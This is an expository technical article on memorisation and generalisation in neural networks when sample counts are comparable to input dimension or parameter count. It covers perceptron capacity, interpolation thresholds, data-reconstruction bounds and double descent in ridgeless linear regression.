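# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks when training samples are about as many as input dimensions

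## Samples, input dimension and parameters: the quantities compared

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the things in them. The purpose is nearly always generalisation, which means getting right answers on examples outside the collection. But a network can also do well on its training examples through memorisation, by retaining information specific to each one.

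Statisticians long saw memorisation and generalisation as conflicting. Classical bounds guarantee generalisation for models too limited to fit arbitrary labels. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) sums up this view as "generalization begins where memorization ends". In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that modern networks, which generalise well on real labels, can also fit random labels, so the ability to memorise does not prove that a model will fail on new data.

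One later proposal is that a network with about as many parameters as training samples lacks the capacity to memorise and has to learn the task. Whether this is right depends first on whether the number of samples is compared with the number of parameters or the number of input dimensions. These comparisons are equivalent in some models and very different in others.

### Samples, inputs, weights and hidden units

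The training set holds n samples. Each is an input x, a list of d numbers, together with a label y. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, has d = 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072. The model has p trained parameters, counting only the weights that training changes. A network with one hidden layer also has a width m, the number of its hidden units. With one common choice of scaling factors it computes

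$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Hidden unit i computes a weighted sum of the d inputs, using its own weights w_i, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function σ. The output layer sums the outputs of the m hidden units with weights a_i. The first layer has md weights and the output layer has m, so a network that trains all of them has p = m(d + 1) parameters.

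Training error is the average error on the n training samples. Test error, or generalisation error, is the average error on new samples from the same source, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly. The interpolation threshold is the largest number of samples that a given model can fit exactly for a given type of data.

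Many of the exact results concern training with ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty of strength λ on the squared size of the weights. The learner then minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

A larger λ keeps the weights small but makes the fit less exact. If a model is linear in its weights and has more of them than it needs to fit the training samples exactly, then as λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the interpolating solution with the smallest weights.

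The random-feature model has the same shape as the full network, but its first layer is fixed at random values and only the p = m output weights are trained. Its output is linear in these weights, which makes it closely related to kernel methods. Kernel methods predict from a fixed set of features, and their predictions can be written as a weighted sum of similarities K(x, x_i) between the new input x and each training input x_i. As m goes to infinity, random-feature regression becomes kernel regression. The neural tangent model is also linear in its trained parameters. It replaces the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights, and has p = md when restricted to the first layer.

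*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations to show why p should count only trained weights. It fits two linear models, the random features model and the tangent model, by least squares and finds a cusp in the test error of each near n = p. The cusp is near n = m for random features and near n = md for the tangent model, although both models start from the same network with the same md random first-layer weights.

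### A worked case with 1,000 input dimensions

A linear model, f(x) = w · x, has one weight per input dimension, so p = d. Comparing n with d and comparing n with p are then the same comparison. Adding hidden units separates them:

| Model, with d = 1,000 | p | n that matches d | n that matches p | n/d when n = p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 hidden units, all weights trained | 10,010 | 1,000 | 10,010 | about 10 |
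| 500 hidden units, all weights trained | 500,500 | 1,000 | 500,500 | about 500 |

For the 10-unit network, matching n to p takes about ten times as many samples as matching n to d, and this ratio stays near ten as d grows. At d = 2,000, for example, the network has 20,010 weights. Theorists therefore treat "n proportional to d" and "n proportional to p" as one regime for narrow networks, though the constant factor matters when counting real samples.

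If the width of the 500-unit network grows in proportion to the input dimension, its parameter count grows as d², faster than any fixed multiple of d. For example, doubling d to 2,000 and m to 1,000 raises p about fourfold, to 2,001,000. At n = d = 1,000, the 500-unit network is heavily overparameterised, with about 500 trained weights per sample. Freezing its first layer reduces p to 500, half the number of samples.

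Papers use the letter α for several ratios, so the same value of α can correspond to different numbers of samples. Farné and colleagues use it for n/d; Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) use it for n/d² in *Statistical physics of deep learning*; and Montanari and Urbani (2025) use it for n/(md) in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*. If d = 1,000 and m = 500, then α = 1 means 1,000, 1,000,000 and 500,000 samples respectively.

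### Data from a known teacher

To derive exact formulas for test error, theorists need to know completely how the data are generated. They usually use the teacher-student setting. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, traces this setting to Gardner and Derrida in 1989. A target model, the teacher, has random weights and labels random inputs, sometimes with added noise. A second model, the student, receives only the inputs and labels. The inputs are typically independent Gaussian numbers, so the only structure the student can learn is the teacher's rule.

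Teachers vary considerably in how hard they are to learn. Farné and colleagues use the sign of a single weighted sum of the inputs. Montanari and Urbani focus on labels that depend on the input through one hidden direction u, y = φ(u · x) plus noise, where φ is a nonlinear function. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, the teacher is a full network with the same architecture as the student. The student is Bayesian, meaning that it weights every setting of its parameters by how well that setting explains the data. It is given the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn, but not the weights themselves. Its test error is the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest average error that any method could reach on that data.

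The teacher's hidden units are known, so one can also measure whether individual student units have aligned with them, which is not possible with real data. This alignment is called specialisation, and a student may predict fairly well without it. Feature learning is the broader term for any data-driven change in the hidden layers that makes task-relevant directions available.

Barbier and colleagues concede that using a network to generate the data "may look artificial", but defend the choice because networks can represent very general classes of functions. Results for random teachers and Gaussian inputs still describe only one kind of task. The Bayes-optimal error is also the lowest average error achievable from the data, and gradient descent may not reach it.

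### What grows and what stays fixed

Theories of large networks send some of the counts to infinity and hold certain ratios fixed. The main choices are these:

| Regime | Stays fixed | Grows | n compared with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or random-feature model, all counts proportional | n/d and p/d | n, d and p | n/p fixed |
| Few hidden units, all trained, n proportional to d | m and n/d | n and d; p grows as d | n/p fixed |
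| Wide trained network, n proportional to d | m/d and n/d | n, d and m; p grows as d² | n/p falls to zero |
| Wide trained network, n proportional to d² | m/d and n/d² | n, d and m; p grows as d² | n/p fixed |
| Infinite samples | m/d, with n already infinite | d and m | unlimited samples per parameter |
| Infinite width | the power of d that n follows, with m already infinite | n and d | unlimited parameters per sample |

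The top three rows are in the proportional regime, where n and d grow together with n/d fixed. The ratio n/p also stays fixed in two of these rows, but for the wide trained network it stays fixed only if n grows quadratically with d, as in the fourth row.

Memorisation is not an issue in the infinite-sample limit, because the learner has access to the whole data distribution and training and test error coincide. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) adopt this limit in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* for this kind of reason, since label noise then provably has no influence on the learned model. Any remaining error comes from what the network cannot represent or what training fails to find.

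At infinite width, data are scarce relative to parameters, and whether the network learns features depends on how its output is scaled. With a factor of 1/√m in front of the sum over the m hidden units, each weight barely moves during training and the network becomes a kernel method with features fixed in advance. With a factor of 1/m instead, the weights have to move further to produce the same output, so the hidden layer adapts to the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, calls it "now widely accepted" that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

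### Why large limits give exact curves

The test error of one network after one training run depends on which samples it saw and, in most cases, on its random starting weights. This dependence fades in a large system. For example, the average of the squares of a Gaussian input's d coordinates has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/d), which is about 0.045 at d = 1,000 and ten times smaller at d = 100,000. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging, meaning that every random draw gives the same value in the limit of infinite size. The overview compares this to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which still describes a real parcel of gas.

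The proportional regime is useful because the fluctuations vanish but learning remains difficult. The inner product of two independent Gaussian inputs, divided by d, is typically of size 1/√d, or about 0.03 at d = 1,000, so any two training inputs are nearly perpendicular. But each input overlaps slightly with all the others, and the sum of the squares of those n small overlaps is close to n/d. If d stays fixed while n grows, as in classical statistics, the amount of data per dimension grows without limit. If n/d stays fixed instead, the interference between samples approaches a fixed level, and the error becomes a definite function of n/d and the other fixed ratios.

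The limit is often a good approximation at modest sizes. Ghorbani and colleagues report that their asymptotic results match simulations quantitatively from about d = 100, and Barbier and colleagues compare their curves with networks of d = 150 and m = 75. Formulas described as "exact" have not always been proved. Those of Barbier and colleagues come from the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that is not generally rigorous. They also assume that network outputs on a fresh input follow a joint Gaussian distribution, a hypothesis that the simulations support.

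### The order of limits

When two counts go to infinity, the limit can depend on the order in which they do so. For n samples and p parameters, the fraction n/(n + p) tends to 1 as n grows with p fixed, and to 0 as p grows with n fixed. If both grow in proportion, it tends to a value between 0 and 1, which is 1/2 when n = p. A theorem about infinite samples and a theorem about infinite width can therefore both be true of the same architecture but give very different results, and neither necessarily describes a network with similar numbers of samples and parameters.

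Two limits commute, meaning their order does not matter, when the network's output approaches the same value however the two quantities grow relative to each other. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) treats width and number of layers as such a pair for one simplified architecture. Commutation must be shown separately for each model.

Montanari and Urbani give an example in which the result depends on how n, d and the network's width m grow. They study a two-layer network with output scaled by 1/m, and let n and d grow at fixed n/d before they let m grow. In their main analysis, n/(md) stays fixed as m grows, so n/d grows too. An overparameterised network with n/(md) = 0.3 eventually interpolates noisy labels, but only because its output weights grow without bound as m does. In an appendix, they hold the output weights at 1 and increase m at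 fixed n/d. The network then fits pure noise only if n/d is below about 1.18, even in the limit of infinitely many parameters per sample. This threshold comes from solving approximate equations numerically, and it changes with the noise level and the size of the output weights. The result still shows that what a network can fit depends on the permitted size of its weights as well as their number.

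### Four meanings of memorisation

"Memorisation" covers at least four things.

**Fitting arbitrary labels** tests a model's capacity. The experimenter assigns labels at random and checks whether training can reach zero error. Such a fit does not determine the model's outputs on other inputs. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that perfectly fit the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen images, depending on their initialisation. Models linear in their weights need roughly at least as many parameters as samples (p ≥ n), because each label imposes one equation.

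A model may have to **recall labels that follow no rule** in data where most labels do follow one. English verbs are the standard example, since "jumped" follows a rule and "went" has to be remembered. Farné and colleagues give a fraction ε of the samples random labels of plus or minus one and let a teacher label the rest. They then score the model twice, on new inputs under the teacher's rule and on the randomly labelled training samples. A model that learned only the rule, and learned it perfectly, would get half of the randomly labelled samples wrong. During training the random labels are indistinguishable from ordinary label noise, but the scoring counts recalling them as a success.

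**Reconstructing inputs** means recovering the training data from the model. This takes far more parameters than fitting labels, because each input consists of d numbers. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, put the scale at p well above dn. They trained random-feature models on 100 images with d = 3,072. The models fitted the labels once p reached 100, but the reconstruction error fell only when p was of the order of dn = 307,200. At p = 10dn, they recovered all 100 images. Their theorem covers random-feature models and assumes that the span of the training samples' feature vectors is known. It shows that each recovered input is close to some training input, but the proof that the recovered inputs are all distinct covers only n = 2. If the same scale holds for the 500-unit network above, then at n = p = 500,500 it has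 a thousand times too few parameters for recovering the whole training set this way.

**Generating copies** applies to models that produce new images or text. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) measures it by the largest overlap between a generated sample and any training sample. A common test for language models is to supply the opening of a training passage and check whether the model continues it word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists this as discoverable memorisation. Copies in the output are strong evidence that the model has stored training data, but their absence is only weak evidence against it, since *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) describes cases of memorisation in a statistical sense where extraction is provably impossible.

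### The claim under test

Barbier and colleagues write that the regime in which parameters and data are comparable in number "forces the model to adapt to the task". In Foffano's *How AI Learns*, an article from the physics institute where several of them work, Barbier describes it as the case "where genuine feature learning emerges". The general claim to test is that when the counts are comparable, a network can neither fit its training set trivially nor memorise it, and so has to learn the task.

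The original claim is narrower. It concerns networks with m proportional to d and n proportional to d², a balance that Barbier and colleagues liken to compute-optimal training of language models. These networks must adapt "in order to perform well", so a network that fails to adapt is still possible but predicts less accurately. The group does not extend the claim to wide networks with n proportional to d, which it classes as overparameterised, with only limited feature learning.

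"Comparable" also covers sample counts at which a model behaves differently. For a linear model with d = 1,000, sample counts of 900 and 1,100 are both comparable to d and to p. The model can fit any labels on 900 inputs in general position, because it has more unknowns than equations. On 1,100 such inputs with random real-valued labels, an exact fit is almost surely impossible.

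## How many arbitrary labels a network can fit

Random labels follow no rule, so a model that reproduces all n of them must have memorised them. A model's capacity is the largest n for which it can usually do this. This capacity is the interpolation threshold for random labels, and the threshold can differ when the labels wholly or partly follow a rule.

### Counting the labellings of a linear classifier

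Capacity is easiest to calculate for the perceptron, a classifier that outputs the sign of w · x. Like any linear model, it has p = d, and its decision boundary is a hyperplane (a flat surface) through the origin. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n points with plus or minus one. The perceptron can fit a labelling if some such hyperplane separates the positive points from the negative ones.

Cover (1964) counted these labellings in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. Equivalent theorems already existed in geometry, and Cover used them to work out how much a learning machine can store. The count requires only that the points be in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. This is almost surely true of random points from a continuous distribution.

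Let L(n, d) be the number of labellings of n points that a hyperplane can achieve, and add one more point. For some of these labellings, a separating hyperplane passes exactly through the new point. Tilting it slightly one way or the other puts the point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. For the rest, every separating hyperplane has the new point on the same side, and the labelling extends in only one way. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so L(n, d − 1) labellings extend in two ways. This gives

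$$L(n+1,d)=L(n,d)+L(n,d-1).$$

A single point can take either label, so L(1, d) = 2. Applying the rule repeatedly, as Orhan (2014) does in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, leads to Cover's formula:

$$L(n,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

In three dimensions the numbers are small enough to check by hand:

| n, with d = 3 | Calculation | Achievable labellings | All labellings | Share |
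|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) | 14 | 16 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) | 32 | 64 | 50% |
| 12 | 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) | 134 | 4,096 | 3.3% |

The two labellings missing at n = 4 are impossible because four vectors in three dimensions satisfy a linear relation, c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + c₄x₄ = 0. If each label has the same sign as its coefficient, a w that fits the labels would make all four terms cᵢ(w · xᵢ) positive, but they must add up to zero. The same argument rules out the labelling with every sign flipped, since all four terms would then be negative.

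### Why the threshold is sharp

Dividing L(n, d) by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a perceptron can fit random labels. It equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At n = 2d, the probability is exactly one half in every dimension, by symmetry between heads and tails.

The drop around that point steepens as d grows. The number of heads has mean (n − 1)/2 and standard deviation √(n − 1)/2. If n is 5% above or below 2d, the mean differs from d by an amount proportional to d, but the standard deviation grows only as √d. With d = 10, the probability of a fit is 59% at n = 19 and 41% at n = 21. With d = 1,000, it is about 99% at n = 1,900 and 1.5% at n = 2,100. As d tends to infinity, the drop becomes a step from one to zero at n = 2d.

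Cover concluded that the natural capacity is two random patterns per adjustable weight. The weights need not correspond to input dimensions, because the same count holds for any boundary that is linear in its coefficients. In 1,000 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate about 2,000 randomly labelled points, while a general quadratic surface, which has 501,501 coefficients, can separate about a million. With nonlinear features, memorising labels therefore does not require a small ratio of samples to input dimensions (n/d).

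### Gardner's calculation

In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner found the same threshold by a very different method. She considered all weight vectors of a fixed length and studied the volume of those that classify every training point correctly. Each new random sample removes part of this volume. The logarithm of the volume, divided by d, is self-averaging, so Gardner could compute its average with the replica method and find the ratio n/d at which no solutions remain.

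The calculation also covers a stricter demand, that every point lie at some minimum distance, or margin, from the boundary. Let κ be this margin in units of a random point's typical (root-mean-square) distance from a hyperplane. At capacity,

$$\frac{d}{n}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\kappa-z)^2\bigr],$$

where z is a standard Gaussian number. Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, obtain this formula without replicas. At κ = 0, half of the values of z contribute nothing and the average is 1/2, which gives Cover's n = 2d. At κ = 1, the capacity falls to about 0.52d, so keeping every point a typical distance from the boundary costs roughly three quarters of the capacity. The perceptron is also a favourable case computationally. Its solutions form a convex set, and good algorithms can reach the limit, according to *The space of interactions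 in neural networks* (1989).

Numerical targets are harder to fit than binary labels. A binary label specifies only the sign of the output, so a sample already on the correct side does not constrain the weights. With numerical targets, overshooting is as wrong as undershooting, so every sample constrains the weights. The average in the formula then becomes the average of z², which is 1, and the capacity is n = d. Counting equations and unknowns gives the same result.

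Beyond the threshold, a model can no longer fit arbitrary labels exactly, but it can still partly memorise them. For example, a least-squares fit of d weights to n = 2d purely random targets accounts for half of their variance.

### Two-layer networks

A two-layer network with m hidden units and d inputs has about md parameters, which suggests that it can fit about md labels. Baum proved in 1988 that such a network can fit at least that many binary labels on points in general position, as Montanari and Zhong (2022) recount in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*. Later authors showed that about 4n/d hidden units are enough to fit n numerical targets with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. But gradient descent is unlikely to find the weights they constructed.

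Montanari and Zhong study fits that lie close to the network's random starting weights, where gradient descent can reach them. They use the neural tangent model for the first layer,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{md}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(a_i\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x).$$

The vectors w_i are the fixed starting weights, and the vectors a_i hold the p = md trained parameters. The model can fit arbitrary labels perfectly if and only if the n linear equations for these parameters are independent. Equivalently, the kernel matrix, the n × n table of similarities K(x_i, x_j), must have no zero eigenvalue.

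Montanari and Zhong prove that the smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant once md/(log md)^C ≥ n, for some constant C. When n > md, the network cannot fit arbitrary labels exactly, so the threshold is at n = md up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations at d = 20, training error drops sharply to zero as md passes n, which suggests that the logarithmic factors come from the method of proof.

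The theorem allows any numerical labels, but it makes the strong assumptions that the inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere, the starting weights are random unit vectors, and n is at least proportional to d and at most a power of d. The activation can be almost any function used in practice, but not a low-degree polynomial.

The threshold is near n = md, so a few hidden units are enough to fit arbitrary labels when n is proportional to d. A network as wide as its input reaches its capacity only when n grows as d².

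Fitting noisy labels exactly raises test error surprisingly little when md is well above n. Montanari and Zhong show that the tangent model then predicts almost as well as its infinite-width limit, and that this limit behaves like ridge regression on polynomials of a low degree ℓ, where n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1). If n is proportional to d, the tangent model can learn only the linear part of the target, however wide the network is.

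This happens because the kernel matrix is close to a polynomial part plus a constant v times the identity matrix. The identity part lets the model correct its prediction at each training point separately, so it can match every label, noise included, while hardly changing its predictions elsewhere. On new inputs only the polynomial part matters, and it behaves as if the ridge strength were larger by v. For ReLU and n far below d², v = 1/4. If the input coordinates are of size about 1, the network with no explicit penalty then predicts like linear ridge regression with λ = d.

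This benefit depends on having more parameters than the network needs to fit the samples. In the simulations, test error is large near md = n and falls if either md or n increases. The theorem covers only overparameterised networks and excludes sample counts proportional to d², d³ and so on. It therefore does not apply to the relative sizes of n, d and m that Barbier and colleagues study.

**Fully trained networks.** The tangent model describes a real network only under certain conditions. Montanari and Zhong prove that the two match closely if the network's output is multiplied by a large factor or if the network is very wide. With ordinary scaling, their proof requires the number of parameters, md, to be far above n². At n = d = 1,000, that is well over a million parameters, while the tangent model needs about a thousand. They expect later proofs to narrow this gap.

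They also prove an upper limit for any two-layer network, whatever the training method. If the weights are no larger than some power of d, and the fit must have a margin of at least an inverse power of d, capacity is at most of order md log d. Without such restrictions, the number of parameters need not limit capacity, because a few hidden units with a sawtooth-like activation function can fit any number of labels.

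In deep networks, the number of parameters p needed to fit n samples can also grow more slowly than n. *Memorization With Neural Nets*, by Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, surveys constructions in which narrow ReLU networks with about √n layers fit n well-separated points using roughly d + √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. These constructions prove that a network with fewer parameters than samples can sometimes memorise the labels, but they do not show that training would find the necessary weights.

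Random labels are also unusually hard to fit. Dirksen and colleagues give an algorithm that builds a network to separate two classes exactly, and its size depends on how the classes are arranged in space rather than on n. If a few large balls can cover each class without crossing the boundary, a small network is enough for any number of samples. A network too small to fit random labels may therefore still fit real ones perfectly.

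### From storing labels to storing inputs

Iurada and colleagues found that random-feature models can store their training inputs once the number of trained weights, p, is well above dn, where n is the number of training inputs and d is their dimension. Their reconstruction method uses the fact that if the output weights start at zero, gradient descent leaves them as a weighted sum of the training inputs' feature vectors. An attacker who has the trained weights and the fixed first layer can search for n candidate inputs whose feature vectors combine to give the same weights. The search has p equations, one for each weight, and dn unknown coordinates.

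The equations that govern a network's trained weights may not determine its training inputs uniquely, even when there are at least as many equations as unknowns. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines two-layer classifiers whose activation function is a power of its input. With a linear activation, the equations determine only one weighted sum of the training inputs, and with a quadratic activation only a weighted sum of their pairwise products. Many different training sets share these sums, so widening the network does not make the individual inputs identifiable. With a cubic or higher power, the inputs that lie on the margin are almost surely recoverable if they are linearly independent and the network is wide enough. For a cubic activation and d = 1,000, "wide enough" means at least 500,500 hidden units.

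The theorem of Iurada and colleagues likewise requires a nonlinear activation function. It also assumes independent inputs of equal length without heavy tails, n at most proportional to d, and p much larger than dn(log d)². The linear part of the features would let mixtures of training inputs count as solutions, but the nonlinear part rules them out under these conditions.

The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the attacker knows the span of the training features. An attacker has only the trained weight vector, which is one vector in the n-dimensional space those features span, and candidates could reproduce it without spanning the same space. Iurada and colleagues found numerically that once p exceeded about dn, the candidates that reproduced the trained weights also spanned the training features almost exactly.

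The same two thresholds, n for labels and dn for inputs, appeared on synthetic data with various values of n and d. The method also worked on two-layer ReLU networks and deep residual networks trained by gradient descent on ten images, where the relevant count was the number of last-layer weights. In another test, it recovered 100 images from a two-layer network with 4dn last-layer weights. These attacks used all the trained weights and the last layer's starting values, which outsiders seldom have. With ReLU, some images came back as negatives because the method could not determine their sign.

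Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, remove the assumption about the span. They prove that an exact solution of the attacker's search problem contains a point near every training input if p is large enough. Their proof needs a much larger p, with a bound that grows at least as fast as dn⁴, which is 10¹⁵ before constants when n = d = 1,000. If the data lie in a subspace of r dimensions, r replaces d in the bound, so structured inputs may be easier to recover than unstructured inputs with the same raw dimension.

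With n = d = 1,000, a random-feature model can fit random binary labels with about 500 trained weights and arbitrary numerical labels with about 1,000. Reconstructing the inputs takes far more than dn = 1,000,000 weights, and the logarithmic factor in the theorem of Iurada and colleagues raises that scale to about 48 million.

A model with 100,000 weights would thus store all the labels but probably not all the inputs. Iurada and colleagues suspect that full reconstruction is impossible when the number of weights, p, is far below the number of input coordinates, dn, because weights of fixed numerical precision cannot hold that much information. Some samples might still be recoverable, because a model could store a few unusual inputs.

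### Why capacity does not determine what a network learns

Cover's count also shows how often the training labels can leave the class of a new point undetermined. A new point is ambiguous if some hyperplanes that fit the training labels put it in one class and others put it in the other. The labelling can then extend to the new point in two ways, which is true for a fraction L(n, d − 1)/L(n, d) of the achievable labellings. For d = 3 this fraction is 8/14 with four training points and 12/32 with six. In high dimensions it is close to one up to n = 2d and then falls as d/(n − d), so it is still one half at n = 3d.

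A perceptron can therefore have many exact fits that disagree about new inputs, and its capacity does not determine which one training produces. Cover deliberately left out two influences on the result: real inputs cluster by class, and training algorithms tend to place the boundary midway between the classes.

A model that can fit noise does not necessarily do so. In Montanari and Zhong's model, a positive ridge penalty stops the network from reproducing noisy labels exactly, even though it has enough parameters to do so. Being unable to fit noise also does not guarantee that a network will learn the true rule. For example, a perceptron with n = 100d samples has no chance of fitting random labels, but it also cannot learn a rule in which the label depends only on the length of the input vector.

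## Linear regression: test error when samples equal dimensions

Theorists know the exact test error of linear regression at every ratio of samples n to input dimensions d. Linear regression can memorise arbitrary numerical labels for at most n = d samples, so its test error around that point shows how generalisation changes when a model goes from having just enough capacity to memorise its labels to having slightly too little.

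The teacher is also linear and gives each input x the label y = β · x + ε, where β holds the d true weights and ε is random noise with variance σ². The squared length of β, written r², is the signal strength. The input coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance one, so the inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction.

The student's weights w are the minimum-norm least-squares solution. With more samples than dimensions, a single w minimises the squared training error. With fewer, infinitely many w fit every label, and the solution is the one with the smallest norm. Ridge regression with a penalty approaching zero and gradient descent from zero weights both give the same solution.

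The excess test error is the average squared difference between the student's prediction and the teacher's noiseless output on new inputs. For isotropic inputs, it equals the squared distance between w and β. Measuring the error against noisy labels adds σ², which no method can avoid.

### The exact curves

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, let n and d grow together with g = d/n fixed. They prove that the excess test error approaches

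$$E=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & \text{for } g<1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1g\right)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{g-1} & \text{for } g>1.\end{cases}$$

The first line covers n > d, where the samples carry information about every direction of β. The fit is therefore right on average, and only label noise causes error.

The second line covers n < d. The n training inputs span only n of the d dimensions, and the minimum-norm fit has zero weight in the rest. A random n-dimensional subspace captures on average a fraction n/d of the squared length of β, so the student misses r²(1 − n/d), which is the first term. The second term is again the effect of label noise.

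With d = 1,000, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the formulas give these values:

| n | g = d/n | Missed signal | Effect of noise | Excess error | Excess error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1,100 | 0.91 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | diverges | diverges | 0.39 |
| 900 | 1.11 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
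| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

A student that always predicted zero would have an excess error of r² = 1. Least squares has a higher error than this between 750 and 1,250 samples. With 500 samples its error is 0.75, and it would need more than 1,333 samples to get below that.

The values in the table are limits, but they are accurate at d = 1,000. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the average error for Gaussian inputs at any finite n and d. At n = 900 and n = 1,100, this error differs from the table by about 1%. The limit also holds for non-Gaussian inputs, as long as their coordinates don't have very heavy tails.

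### Why noise does so much damage near n = d

The sample covariance matrix describes how much the training inputs vary in each direction. The true variance is one in every direction, but a finite sample varies more in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances along its principal directions. For large n and d with n > d, they spread out between (1 − √g)² and (1 + √g)². The smallest is about 0.09 at n = 2,000 and about 0.002 at n = 1,100.

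Least squares estimates the weight in each direction from how the labels change along it. If the training inputs have variance s in a direction, label noise gives the estimated weight an error of variance σ²/(ns). At n = 1,100, this variance is about 460 times larger in the direction where s is smallest than it would be if s were one. New inputs have variance one in every direction, so the errors in the weights carry over to the predictions. Summing the error variances over all d directions gives σ²g/(1 − g).

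*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) follows the effect of adding one sample at a time when n is below d. Each new input can be split into a part within the span of the earlier inputs and a part orthogonal to it. The model already fits the earlier labels, so to fit the new one as well, it can change its weights only along the orthogonal part, whose squared length is about d − n. With 100 samples in 1,000 dimensions, that part has length about 30, and correcting a prediction by 1 requires a weight change of about 1/30. With 999 samples, its length is typically about 1 and sometimes far less, so the same correction requires a change about thirty times larger, and sometimes far more.

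Each new sample therefore has a benefit and a cost. It reveals one more direction of β, which lowers the missed signal by r²/d on average. But it also adds about (σ² + V)/(d − n) to the error, where V is the noise effect already in the fit. Since V is σ²n/(d − n), the cost exceeds the benefit once

$$n>d\left(1-\frac{\sigma}{r}\right).$$

In the example, the average test error starts to rise at n = 500 and keeps rising until n = 1,000. With less noise, the rise starts later. At σ = 0.1 it starts at n = 900, and in Nakkiran's simulations with that noise level and d = 1,000, the average error over 50 trials followed the predicted curve. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal, each added sample up to n = d increases the error on average.

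At n = d, the part of the last input outside the span of the others is a single Gaussian number z, and the fit divides by z. The average of 1/z² is infinite, and Belkin and colleagues show that the expected error is infinite whenever n is within one of d. Any training set still gives a finite error, but nearly degenerate sets are common enough to make the average infinite.

Without noise (σ = 0), the test error has no peak and falls linearly from r² at n = 0 to zero at n = d. However, any part of the signal that the student cannot represent acts as noise. Hastie and colleagues consider labels that depend partly on inputs the student does not receive. If these hidden inputs are independent of the visible ones and account for a fifth of a signal of strength 1, the student behaves as if the labels had noise of variance 0.2, even if the labels are exact.

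Unregularised linear regression with noise therefore generalises worst when the number of samples equals the number of dimensions. Slightly more samples remove the model's capacity to memorise, but it still generalises poorly. At n = 1,100 it can no longer fit arbitrary labels exactly, yet least squares still fits a share d/n of the noise variance, or 91%. Its mean squared error is about 0.02 on the training labels and 2.75 on new noisy labels. This refutes the general argument that a model with slightly too few parameters to memorise its data must learn the rule. It does not contradict what Barbier and colleagues say about wide networks, because a linear model has no hidden layer to adapt.

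### The best ridge penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression shrinks the estimated weights, and it shrinks them most in the directions where the training inputs vary least. These are the directions where noise does the most damage. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the best penalty is λ = dσ²/r² at every sample size, according to Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*. In the example it is 250. The expected excess error is then the average, over training sets, of

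$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\sigma^2}{s_i+\lambda},$$

where the s_i are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix multiplied by n. A direction with no data has s_i = 0 and contributes r²/d, its full share of the signal. No direction can contribute more than this, so the total never exceeds the error of predicting zero.

The formula also shows why the peak disappears. An extra sample cannot lower these eigenvalues, so no term in the sum can grow. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to prove that more data never increases the average test error, for every n and d and not only in the limit. The same is true of penalties larger than the best one.

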